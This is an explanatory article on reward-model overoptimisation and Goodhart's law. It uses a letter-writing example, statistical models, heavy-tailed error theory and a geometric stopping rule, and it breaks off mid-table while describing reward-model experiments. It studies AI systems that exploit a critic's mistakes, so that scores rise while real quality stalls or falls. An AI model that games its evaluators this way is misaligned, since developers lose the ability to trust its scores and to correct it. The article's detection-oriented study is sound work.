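# Optimising against a single critic, and how a held-out second critic detects the loss of real quality

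## What it means to optimise against a critic and to hold one out

Developers often improve an AI system by scoring its outputs with another program and adjusting the system until the scores rise. The scoring program makes mistakes, and after enough adjustment the system produces outputs that exploit them. The scores then keep rising while the outputs stop improving or get worse. One way to detect this is to score the outputs with a second program that has no influence on the adjustment, and compare the two sets of scores.

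Suppose developers are training a writing assistant to draft business letters. A language model, judge A, gives each draft a mark out of ten, and the developers tune the assistant to raise that mark. A different language model, judge B, marks the same drafts, but the developers only log its marks and don't use them to tune the assistant. Over the first thousand training steps, A's average mark rises from 6.0 to 7.5 and B's from 6.0 to 7.2. Over the next thousand, A's average rises to 8.6 while B's falls to 6.8. From A's marks alone, the developers would think the second thousand steps had improved the letters nearly as much as the first. The drop in B's marks gives them a reason to read the letters.

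The numbers in this example are made up, but models are trained this way. *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (2025) describes training a small model for creative writing on the verdicts of a language-model judge, which gave each text a 0 or a 1. Such judges can be badly wrong about prose. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) had language models compare sections of real academic papers with versions by GPT-5.6 or Opus 4.8, and the standard judging methods scored the machine text above high-quality human writing. An assistant tuned on those judges would learn to write more like the machine text. (This assumes the expert's section is better, which is reasonable but open to dispute.) *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reports a cruder error. One judge, an early training stage of the open model Zephyr, had to pick the more creative of two texts, and 87% of the time it chose a story's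 words in scrambled order over the story itself.

### The parts of the setup

The developers want letters with high **true quality**, U. They usually cannot observe U, or can do so only at a cost, for instance by paying experienced letter-writers to read every draft. A **critic** is anything that scores outputs: a language model acting as judge, an automatic metric, a suite of software tests, or a person. The **training critic**, A, is the critic whose score the tuning is meant to raise. The **held-out critic**, B, scores the same outputs but plays no part in optimising or selecting them. If the developers consulted the log to decide which version of the assistant to release, B would have helped to select it and would no longer be held out. B can also be a person, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends held-out human judgments for the final system.

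B is kept apart because tuning rewards whatever raises A's score, including A's mistakes. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a scoring model that had accidentally learned to give high marks to responses containing apologies. Tuning on that scorer rewards a system for apologising. A different scorer without this quirk gives the apologies no extra credit, and because the system was not tuned on it, its own quirks have not been exploited to raise its marks in the same way.

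**Inflation** is A's score minus true quality for the optimised outputs, and the **gap** is A's score minus B's score for the same outputs, in each case on a common scale. Developers want to know the inflation but can compute only the gap.

Many training critics are **reward models**, networks that learn to score outputs from comparisons. People, or another model, mark the better of two answers to the same prompt. The network gives each answer a single score $r$, and training adjusts the network so that $1/(1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)})$, the predicted probability that answer 1 beats answer 2, fits the recorded choices as closely as possible.

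Only the difference $r_1-r_2$ is used, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing, and the raw scores of two reward models have no shared zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore shift each model's scores so that the untuned system averages zero. Their experiments also use a **gold reward model**, a fixed model that supplies the preference labels in place of people and so stands in for true quality. Like a held-out critic, the gold model scores outputs without taking part in the tuning. It differs in that it defines what counts as good in the experiment, while a held-out critic in ordinary use has errors of its own.

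The system being tuned is the **policy**, which assigns a probability to each possible output for a given prompt. The simplest way to push a policy's outputs towards a high score is **best-of-n**, in which the developers draw n letters for the same request, score them all with A and keep the highest-scoring one. This leaves the model's weights unchanged, whereas **reinforcement learning** updates them. The policy writes a letter, A scores it, and an update makes high-scoring letters more probable. The updated policy then writes the next letter, so small shifts accumulate over thousands of steps. Developers can also revise the assistant's standing instructions and keep the revisions that score well. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, treats changing weights, selecting among outputs and revising prompts as ways of exploiting an evaluator's mistakes, so keeping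 the weights fixed does not prevent the problem.

**Optimisation pressure** is how hard the developers have pushed A's score. They can count it in samples or in training steps, or measure how far the policy has moved from where it started. The usual yardstick for the last is the **KL divergence** (Kullback–Leibler divergence), here between the tuned policy $\pi$ and the starting policy $\pi_0$:

$$D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\ln \pi(y\mid x)-\ln \pi_0(y\mid x)\right]$$

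Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is an output of the tuned policy. The divergence is zero if tuning has not changed the policy. It is one nat, the unit used with natural logarithms, if every letter the tuned assistant writes is about 2.7 times as probable as it was before tuning.

For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues compute the divergence directly from n, as $\ln n-(n-1)/n$. It grows slowly, from 0.64 nats with four samples to 5.9 with a thousand and about 10 with 60,000, their largest search. Reinforcement learning produces a much larger divergence for a comparable effect on the score, and they warn against using KL divergence to compare amounts of optimisation across methods, though it works well within one method. Developers who want to keep a policy close to its starting point often subtract a multiple of the divergence, called the **KL penalty**, from A's score during reinforcement learning.

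### Goodhart's law and the Goodhart turn

The general problem is older than machine learning. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation, and each tended to choose the measure of the money supply that had so far moved most steadily with nominal incomes. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart proposed what he called Goodhart's law, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...".

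In a later account, which a central-banking blog posted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. He had observed that an oil shock and a property boom disturbed monetary relationships of every kind in those years, but that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the aggregates the banks had chosen as targets. The aggregates they had not targeted served, roughly, as held-out measures.

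The best-known wording of Goodhart's law came later, in *‘Improving ratings’*, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paper on auditing in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart’s Law* places the sentence on page 308. A year before Strathern, Hoskin (1996) had written in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’* that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". Machine-learning authors, including Gao and colleagues, often credit Hoskin with the modern formulation, while Goodhart credits Strathern.

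Neither wording describes how quality changes as optimisation continues, which matters with critics. Early tuning usually helps, because a reasonable critic is right about many of the differences between a bad letter and a decent one. The **Goodhart turn** is the point after which more optimisation raises the training critic's score but lowers true quality. The usual term for this in papers is **overoptimisation**. In *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his book on reinforcement learning from human feedback, Lambert describes it as pursuit of the proxy that makes the true objective "get better, then get worse". "Reward hacking" is broader and includes other ways of scoring well without doing the task.

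The word overoptimisation is used more loosely than that definition suggests, for at least three different outcomes. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reserves it for a measurable decline under a stronger evaluation signal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, measures its degree by the gap between the optimised reward model's score and a reference model's score, and that gap can grow while both scores are rising. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses the word when the true preference "saturates or decreases", which includes a plateau as well as a decline.

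Suppose that more tuning takes A's score from 1.0 to 2.0, on a scale that true quality shares. These illustrative figures show what might have happened underneath:

| Outcome | True quality | Inflation | What the extra tuning did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflated score, quality still rising | 0.8 → 1.2 | 0.2 → 0.8 | helped, by less than A's score indicates |
| Stall | 0.8 → 0.8 | 0.2 → 1.2 | nothing useful |
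| Fall | 0.8 → 0.4 | 0.2 → 1.6 | harm |

Inflation grows in every row, so a developer cannot decide whether to stop from growing inflation alone. Stopping in the top row would forgo real improvement. A stall wastes computing time and may mislead whoever reads the score, but it does not make the letters worse. The policy has passed the Goodhart turn only in the bottom row, where the developers should go back to an earlier version.

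The theoretical literature separates the last two rows. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls Goodhart's law weak when over-optimising the metric is useless for the true goal and strong when it is harmful, and proves that the difference depends on how often the metric and the goal disagree by a very large amount. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), which sorts the failures into several distinct kinds, also describes optimisation that has become "ineffective or harmful". The top row gets less attention, perhaps because nothing has yet gone wrong, but in that case a developer who reads a large gap as proof of damage will stop too early.

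### Why new prompts do not replace a new critic

Testing on prompts kept out of the tuning can reveal overfitting, but not overoptimisation against a critic. In overfitting, as Lambert explains, a model memorises its training examples, so it does well on those examples and worse on fresh ones by the same measure. In overoptimisation, the model gets better at earning the critic's score even on fresh prompts, but a higher score no longer means that its output is closer to the goal.

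Gao and colleagues describe the relation a little differently. They regard overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law in which the proxy is the score on a finite set of samples and the goal is performance in general. The two views are compatible, and simple arithmetic shows how. Write $A_{old}$ for the tuned policy's average score from A on the prompts used in tuning, $A_{new}$ for its average from A on fresh prompts of equal difficulty, and $U_{new}$ for its true quality on the fresh prompts. Then

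$$A_{old}-U_{new}=(A_{old}-A_{new})+(A_{new}-U_{new})$$

The left side is the total shortfall, which is the training score minus the real quality of what a user gets. The first bracket is overfitting to the prompts and the second is inflation. Suppose A gives the letter-writing assistant 8.6 on the training prompts and 8.5 on new ones, but the real quality of its letters is 6.9. Overfitting then accounts for 0.1 of the shortfall and inflation for 1.6. A test on new prompts with the same critic would reveal only the 0.1.

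*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) is a careful example of the new-prompts test. It used a composite reward and a validation set of 24 tasks to tune the instructions of an agent that researches questions and cites sources. It then used the same reward to score the original and the best instructions on 500 further tasks that shared no topic with anything the optimiser had seen. The average rose from 0.702 to 0.781. The gain on the 24 validation tasks had been larger, and the paper attributes the difference to picking a winner on a small sample with a noisy judge.

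This is good evidence that the improvement carries over to new topics, which is what the study set out to measure. It does not show whether the reports are better in any respect that the reward misjudges. If the reward gives too much credit to some style of citation, it will also do so on all 500 new topics. Breaking the reward into its parts does not solve this problem. Three measures of citation quality each improved by about 0.09 on 200 of the held-out tasks, but those measures are components of the same reward.

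Held-out data can also give false comfort, because a critic can score well on it and still have errors that tuning will exploit. Gao and colleagues set aside 10% of their 100,000 comparisons to check how well each reward model predicted preferences it had not trained on. A good result means that the critic has learned to predict the labels for the kind of output in the comparisons, but optimisation then moves the policy towards other kinds of output. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* notes that reward models which perform alike on their training distribution can assign sharply different rewards once the policy has moved away from it.

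To test for those errors, a developer has to switch to a critic that makes different mistakes, since one with the same mistakes would repeat the old marks. It also helps to change one thing at a time. If the developers compare A's marks on the old prompts with B's marks on new ones and find a drop, they cannot tell whether the assistant has memorised its prompts or exploited its critic. Scoring the new prompts with both critics takes little extra work and separates the two explanations.

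## Why the score outruns quality, and why quality can then fall

Choosing outputs by an imperfect score makes the score overstate their quality, even if the critic has no bias and no particular flaw to exploit. A simple statistical model gives the size of this effect. Quality keeps rising in that model, so a fall needs some further cause. Researchers have proposed several, and which applies depends on the kind of mistakes the critic makes.

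### Inflation from selection alone

Suppose that A's score for a letter is the letter's true quality $U$ plus an error $Z$, so $A=U+Z$. Across letters, $U$ and $Z$ are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and variances $\sigma_U^2$ and $\sigma_Z^2$. The developers want to know what quality to expect from a letter that scores $a$.

If the letter's quality is $u$, its error must be $a-u$. The probability of that combination is proportional to

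$$\exp\left(-\frac{u^2}{2\sigma_U^2}-\frac{(a-u)^2}{2\sigma_Z^2}\right)$$

which, as a function of $u$, is another bell curve. Its centre is the value of $u$ that makes the exponent largest, where $u/\sigma_U^2=(a-u)/\sigma_Z^2$. Solving for $u$ gives the expected quality, and the rest of the score is expected error:

$$\mathbb{E}[U\mid A=a]=\frac{\sigma_U^2}{\sigma_U^2+\sigma_Z^2}\,a,\qquad \mathbb{E}[Z\mid A=a]=\frac{\sigma_Z^2}{\sigma_U^2+\sigma_Z^2}\,a$$

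Quality and error therefore share any gain in score in proportion to their variances.

Let both variances be 1. The assistant drafts 100 letters and the developers keep the one with the highest mark. The scores have a variance of 2, so their standard deviation is 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, which puts the winning letter's score at about 3.55. Half of that is quality and half is luck, so the expected quality is about 1.77 and the inflation is about 1.77 as well. The same calculation for other numbers of letters gives:

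| Letters drafted | Winner's score from A | Winner's expected quality | Expected quality if the developers could choose by U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

Expected quality never falls in this model, however many letters the assistant drafts. Each extra point of score adds half a point of quality, whether the assistant drafts ten letters or 10,000. Going from 100 to 10,000 letters adds almost a full point of quality, but inflation grows by the same amount.

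A noisier critic makes the winning score higher and the winning letter worse. If the error variance is 4 instead of 1, the winner among 100 letters scores about 5.61, but its expected quality is only 1.12. Developers therefore cannot compare two critics by the scores they give their own winners.

Decision analysts call this effect the **optimizer's curse**. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) credits Smith and Winkler (2006) with observing that optimising leads to overestimates even if no single estimate is biased. Suppose a critic whose errors have a variance of 1 marks many batches of 100 equally good letters. Its average mark is right, but the highest mark in a batch, which is the one the developers act on, is about 2.51 too high.

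*Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the correction. With equal variances, the correction halves every score, so the winner's 3.55 becomes 1.77. This removes the inflation on average, but the same letter still wins because halving every score doesn't change their order. The correction would change the choice only if the critic were less reliable on some letters than on others.

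Independence is a strong assumption. Dropping it still does not produce a Goodhart turn as long as quality and error follow a joint normal distribution, a case that Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, work out. If $c$ is the covariance between quality and error, expected quality is the score multiplied by

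$$\frac{\sigma_U^2+c}{\sigma_U^2+\sigma_Z^2+2c}$$

This is a straight line, so it cannot first rise and then fall. If $c$ is below $-\sigma_U^2$, the line slopes downwards, but then the critic gives worse letters higher marks from the start and tuning never helps. Majka and El-Mhamdi exclude that case by assuming quality varies more than the error.

They call the outcome "benign" Goodhart because quality keeps rising even though the correlation between score and quality among the top-scoring outputs shrinks towards zero. In the example with equal variances, the correlation is 0.71 over all letters but only about 0.30 among the top 1%. Developers who looked only at their best-scoring letters would find that scores were weakly correlated with quality, but they would be wrong to conclude that quality had started to fall.

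### Critics that extrapolate

A learned critic is trained on only some kinds of output, and tuning can lead the policy to produce other kinds. Suppose $x$ measures the amount of detail in a letter and quality is $x-x^2/8$, so detail helps at first and then becomes clutter. A critic trained on letters with $x$ between 0 and 2 learns the rule "score = $x$".

On letters like those, the critic looks excellent. Quality rises with $x$ over the whole range, so the critic picks the better letter in every comparison, including any that the developers set aside as a test. If the letters are spread evenly over the range, its scores have a correlation of 0.996 with quality. But the rule diverges from quality as letters become more detailed:

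| Detail, x | Critic's score | Quality | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 6 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

Quality peaks at $x=4$, with twice as much detail as any letter the critic learned from, and falls back to zero at $x=8$. Between $x=2$ and $x=4$, the policy's letters are outside the critic's training range but still improving. Evidence that the letters have left that range is therefore a warning that the critic's test results no longer apply, but it doesn't show that quality has fallen.

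How soon tuning reaches the peak depends on the method. If the untuned assistant almost never writes a letter with $x$ above 4, best-of-n may not find one even in a large batch, but reinforcement learning can raise $x$ past 4 in small steps.

The formula gives an unusually smooth curve, so developers have some chance of seeing the gains slow down before they reverse. *Embedded Agency* warns that systems outside the familiar range can behave very differently with little or no notice. It compares the difference between selecting noise and leaving that range to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation.

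### Qualities that the critic leaves out

A critic can correctly measure everything it covers and still cause harm through what it omits. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a system that optimises only some of the things people care about when all of them compete for limited resources.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommender system. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, and overall utility is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so in their model the squares of the four amounts can add up to no more than 100. Diversity is costly to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the designers reward only revenue and engagement.

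Suppose, for illustration, that the system starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 units each of diversity and well-being. This uses the whole budget, since 1 + 1 + 49 + 49 = 100. The rewarded score is 2 and utility is 16. Moving resources towards revenue and engagement raises utility at first, because under a limit on squares the seventh unit of anything uses far more of the budget than the second. When all four amounts are 5, the score is 10 and utility reaches its maximum of 20. The optimiser keeps going because it can still raise the score. It ends with about 7.07 units each of revenue and engagement and, if amounts cannot go below zero, none of the other two. The score and utility are then both about 14.1, so utility is below its starting value of 16.

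Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that utility eventually fell below its starting level whichever two attributes the designers rewarded. They also prove that whenever optimisation converges, it drives every unrewarded attribute to its lowest possible value, because any amount left could be given up for a little more of a rewarded one. This need not leave people worse off overall. A loss is guaranteed only if large changes in any direction eventually make the world impossible or undesirable, and some unrewarded attribute can fall far enough. If that attribute can fall without limit, so can utility, whichever optimisation algorithm is used.

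Under some technical conditions, the requirement about large changes holds when each attribute has diminishing returns, as is common. Each further unit of resource put into the attribute then adds less utility, and the addition shrinks towards zero. In the letter example, a judge might mark tone and clarity without checking facts. If letters are limited to 200 words, courtesies that raise the mark take space from the facts the reader needs. Without the limit, tuning on tone would give the assistant no particular reason to drop the facts, so it might keep them.

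One remedy in the model is for the system to hold the unrewarded attributes constant, so that every gain in score is a gain in utility. If it can't, designers can keep changing what they reward, choosing at each stage the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resource. Both remedies require some knowledge of what the original score left out.

### Rare, very large errors

Extrapolation and omission are systematic errors. Random errors can also undo the gains from selection if a few of them are very large. Suppose that a critic measures quality exactly, except that one letter in 1,000, regardless of its quality, contains a phrase that adds 20 points to its mark. Quality again follows a normal distribution with a variance of 1. The average results of keeping the top-scoring letter are:

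| Letters drafted | Winner's score | Winner's quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 4.2 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 14.0 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 21.5 | 1.5 |
| 100,000 | 22.5 | 2.5 |

A batch of 1,000 has a 63% chance of containing at least one letter with the phrase, and such a letter beats any letter without it, however good. Quality recovers in very large batches because many letters contain the phrase and the best of them wins. It would not recover if there were always a rarer phrase worth even more points. The critic's error would then be **heavy-tailed**, meaning the probability of an error larger than $z$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $z$ grows, whereas normally distributed errors are light-tailed.

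El-Mhamdi and Hoang show how much depends on the tail. In their simplest cases quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the error is independent of it, and the developers keep every output that scores above a threshold $m$. An output of quality $g$ passes if its error exceeds $m-g$. What matters is how much more often a perfect output passes than a worthless one, and how that ratio changes as the threshold rises. The ratios below are for a normal error with standard deviation 1, an exponential error with mean 1, and a power-law error that exceeds $z$ with probability $z^{-2.5}$, for $z$ of at least 1:

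| Error | Threshold 2 | Threshold 4 | Threshold 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 7.0 | 43 | 291 |
| Exponential | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Power law | 5.7 | 2.1 | 1.6 |

With normal errors, raising the threshold increases the advantage of good outputs. With exponential errors, it cuts every output's chance of passing by the same factor, so the mix of outputs that pass stays the same and quality reaches a plateau. With power-law errors, good outputs lose their advantage as the threshold rises. At a threshold of 100, a good output is only 1.03 times as likely to pass as a worse one, so the outputs that pass are almost a random sample. Average quality therefore rises at first, then drops sharply to what it would be with no selection.

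El-Mhamdi and Hoang count the power-law case as strong Goodhart, because further selection reduces quality. Quality falls from its peak to the level of the untuned policy, but no lower. The result depends on how the tail of the error compares with that of quality. If quality follows a power law with a thicker tail than the error's, the highest scores come mostly from excellent outputs, and the correlation between score and quality among those outputs approaches 1.

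El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest, as a rough limit, that developers who suspect heavy tails keep at least a share $\sqrt{1/\rho^2-1}$ of outputs, where $\rho$ is the correlation between score and quality over all outputs. Even with a correlation of 0.99, developers would have to keep at least the top 14%. Best-of-100 keeps the top 1%, which would require a correlation of 0.99995, although in the normal model it was worthwhile with 0.71. The limit is far from universal. When El-Mhamdi and Hoang gave quality a power-law tail too, thinner than the error's, a strong effect appeared only when selection reached about one output in four million.

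El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender whose user gradually comes to want whatever the recommender has been showing. The measure they used to choose among 100,000 versions of the recommender underestimated this drift. Across the versions, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's actual satisfaction. But the version with the highest measured score, 61,099, had a true score of 986, while the best available version had a true score of 56,539. They don't regard such a simple simulation as compelling evidence about real systems, but it does show that an ordinary correlation can be a poor guide to the quality of the top-scoring option.

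*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) extends the result to a broad class of heavy-tailed errors. If error and quality are independent and quality has a much lighter tail, expected quality returns to the untuned policy's average as the threshold rises. The paper calls this complete loss of benefit "catastrophic", but it does not predict outputs worse than the untuned policy's.

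Kwa and colleagues also show that a KL penalty gives no protection in such a case. Suppose the starting policy produces outputs scoring above 10,000 with a probability of one in ten billion, as it would under the power law in the table. A tuned policy could produce them once in 10,000 outputs and otherwise behave as before. Its average score would rise by more than 1, yet the KL divergence would be only about 0.0013 nats, against 0.64 for best-of-4. Average quality would hardly change, since 9,999 outputs in 10,000 would be no different. Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist whenever the starting policy's scores are heavy-tailed, but not that training will find one. They think training is more likely to increase both the score and the divergence.

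The theorems lead to quite different predictions, depending on what they assume:

| Critic's error | Relation to quality | Quality under extreme selection | Result from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail thinner than any exponential | Independent; quality has no upper limit | Rises without limit | Kwa and colleagues |
| Exponential | Independent; quality bounded | Plateau above the starting average | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
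| Power law | Independent; quality bounded | Starting average: no gain | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
| Heavy-tailed | Independent; quality much lighter-tailed | Starting average: no gain | Kwa and colleagues |
| Power law | Largest errors on the worst outputs | Lowest possible value: harm | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
| Power law | Thicker tail for worse outputs | Falls without limit: harm | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |

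In every row that ends in harm, the error depends on quality. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's example of unlimited harm, the critic would pass many ordinary checks because its errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of quality. The only difference is that very large errors are somewhat more common on worse outputs, and sufficiently strong selection finds those errors. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, worthless outputs tend to receive the largest errors. Quality falls to zero, and it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, so a lighter tail is not always safer. These constructed examples prove that such harm is possible, but they don't show how often real critics have errors of this kind.

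Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (word fragments) and, with the larger reward model, 16,000 sequences from a chat model. The scores of the chat model's text looked approximately normal. The larger reward model's scores on random text were ambiguous, though consistent with a light tail. They also searched for sequences with very high scores. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would move more than 13 nats from the chat model and raise its average score by less than 0.03. This suggests light-tailed errors, although they could search only a tiny part of the possible text.

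If reward models have light-tailed errors, heavy tails do not explain why quality fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments, which the next section describes. Kwa and colleagues think a more likely explanation is that error and quality are dependent, because text that exploits a reward model may also have features that people dislike. They acknowledge that a better search might still find heavy tails, or that Gao and colleagues' reward models might have them.

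An example from Kwa and colleagues shows how selection can fail when a critic's errors depend on quality, even if those errors are light-tailed and unbiased. Quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The critic is exactly right about outputs whose quality is above 1 or below −1, and makes normally distributed errors with variance 4 on the middling outputs in between. An output that scores above 6 is then more than a million times as likely to be a middling one with a lucky error as a superb one with an accurate score. Kwa and colleagues say that the expected quality of the selected outputs approaches 0 as the threshold rises. The limit should be 1, because the better middling outputs pass a very high threshold more often than the worse ones. With either limit, quality stays low however hard the developers select, whereas it would grow indefinitely if the errors had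 the same light tail but were independent of quality.

### A geometric account and a rule for stopping

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation of why quality can rise and then fall in reinforcement learning, where a system makes a sequence of choices. The paper uses **Markov decision processes**, the standard mathematical model of such tasks. At each step the system is in one of several states and takes an action, and the state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. A reward function assigns points to each action in each state.

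Karwowski and colleagues describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, giving later steps less weight. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point in space, and the points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. A policy's total reward is the sum of each frequency multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. A reward function is therefore a direction in this space, and policies further along it earn more. The critic's reward and the true reward are two such directions, with an angle between them.

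Training typically starts inside the solid and moves in the critic's direction. If that direction is less than 90° from the true reward's, the true reward rises as well. Eventually the policy reaches a face of the solid and cannot go straight on. It then moves along the face in whichever direction raises the critic's score fastest. If this new direction is more than 90° from the true reward's, the true reward starts to fall.

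A two-dimensional example shows how true reward can rise and then fall while the critic's score keeps rising. Suppose the critic's score increases fastest due east and the true reward increases fastest 60° north of east, each by one point per unit of distance. The policy first moves 2 units east, which raises the critic's score by 2 points and the true reward by 1. It then meets a wall that runs 60° south of east and moves along it. Each unit along the wall adds half a point to the critic's score but lowers the true reward by half a point, because the wall's direction is 120° from the true reward's.

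Each time the path meets another face, it gains less score per unit of distance and the risk of a fall grows. A larger angle between the two rewards also increases the risk. Karwowski and colleagues tested how often a fall occurs in small artificial environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated processes with up to 512 states. In 19.3% of their experiments, the true reward rose and then dropped. Because they generated the rewards at random, this figure is weak evidence of how often a fall occurs with carefully designed critics.

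The same geometry gives a rule for stopping early. Developers divide the latest gain in the critic's score by the distance the policy moved to get it, and stop when the result falls below $\sin\theta$ times the strength of the critic's reward, where $\theta$ is the largest angle by which the critic's reward could differ from the true one. In the flat example, $\theta$ is 60° and $\sin\theta$ is 0.87. Moving east raises the critic's score by 1 point per unit, so the developers continue. Moving along the wall would raise it by 0.5, so they stop at the wall, where the true reward peaks.

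The rule works because a path that earns less than $\sin\theta$ per unit lies more than $90°-\theta$ from the critic's direction. If the true reward differed from the critic's by $\theta$ on the other side, it would lie more than 90° from the path, and continuing would reduce it. But the true reward could equally lie 60° south of east. The wall runs in exactly that direction, so stopping would give up a point of true reward for every unit of wall. The rule prevents a loss in the worst case but gives up reward in the others. In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, it prevented every drop but lost on average between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment.

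To use the rule, developers must know an upper limit on the critic's error before they start. If their value of $\theta$ is too small, the policy may lose as much true reward as it would have without the rule. If their value is too large, they avoid the drop but stop sooner than necessary. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating $\theta$ from the amount of data behind a learned reward, or from expert judgments of the true reward. The rule also requires knowing how often the policy takes each action in each state, which takes a lot of computation to estimate in large environments.

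Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers cannot locate the breaking point in advance, and conclude that general-purpose AI systems need a limit on optimisation as a matter of principle. Karwowski and colleagues' guarantee does not refute this, because it relies on a bound that developers of such systems may have no reliable way to obtain. Maier and colleagues also suggest that strong optimisation plausibly leads to a harmful regime by default. The theorems support this claim less well, because the outcome depends on the shape of the errors and how they relate to quality. Even if developers cannot predict the breaking point, they may still be able to detect it during tuning by measuring quality independently.

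### Which kinds of Goodhart effect produce a turn

Manheim and Garrabrant sort Goodhart effects into four types by cause. **Regressional** Goodhart occurs because selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its noise. Their simple model is a goal plus normal noise, as in the best-of-100 example, and in it selection inflates the score without making quality fall. They regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure. A blog post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, objects that this does not seem to be what the original law was about. The objection has some force, because selection in the normal model leaves the relation between score and expected quality unchanged, whereas Goodhart's monetary relationships broke down. Independent heavy-tailed errors complicate the classification because they also involve selecting for noise but can make quality rise and then fall.

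**Extremal** Goodhart occurs when selection pushes a system into a region where the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds. It readily makes quality rise and then fall. In one version, the measure is too simple, such as the rule "score = $x$" for a quality of $x-x^2/8$. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a similar case where a model leaves out higher-order terms because they are small in the region it was fitted to. The relation itself can also change, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Omitted attributes and the geometric account fit best here, because both involve a trade-off that starts out harmless and becomes harmful.

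In **causal** Goodhart, acting on a measure breaks its connection with the goal. A teacher who alters pupils' grades raises the measure but leaves their learning unchanged, so the score is inflated without any fall in quality. Adding a phrase that a judge happens to reward does the same for a letter, unless the phrase displaces something useful. More extreme interventions can be counterproductive. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is building so many windmills in a windy place that they change the wind, so the measurements behind the plan no longer apply.

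In **adversarial** Goodhart, another agent with its own goals may deliberately exploit any of these weaknesses, which can inflate the score alone or also lower quality. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, a story they treat as possibly legendary. In the story, people bred cobras to collect the bounty, and there ended up being more cobras than before.

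## The rise and fall of quality as measured in reward-model experiments

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), from the AI company OpenAI, tested whether quality falls when language models are optimised against a real critic. The researchers trained a reward model on human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, then used reinforcement learning to tune several policies towards its preferences by different amounts. Labellers compared the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light tuning improved the summaries, but heavier tuning made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences. One policy, 250 nats from its starting point, wrote long, poor and eccentric summaries, though they still gave the rough gist of each post.

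### Replacing people with a gold model

Human judgments are expensive, and a smooth curve needs a great many of them because the differences between policies can be small. Gao and colleagues therefore used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable weights) in place of human judges. Their starting policy was usually a 1.2-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 that had learned to follow instructions from human demonstrations. It generated pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the answer with the higher gold score always counted as better. Human labels are much less consistent; labellers in Stiennon and colleagues' project agreed with one another 72% of the time.

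Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these 100,000 comparisons. They then used each proxy as a training critic, optimising against it by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and had the gold model score the resulting answers.

One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" As the search grew, a proxy with 12 million parameters picked these answers:

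| Answers searched | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A rambling reply about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado full of sharp debris | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 10,000 | A hole drilled into rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

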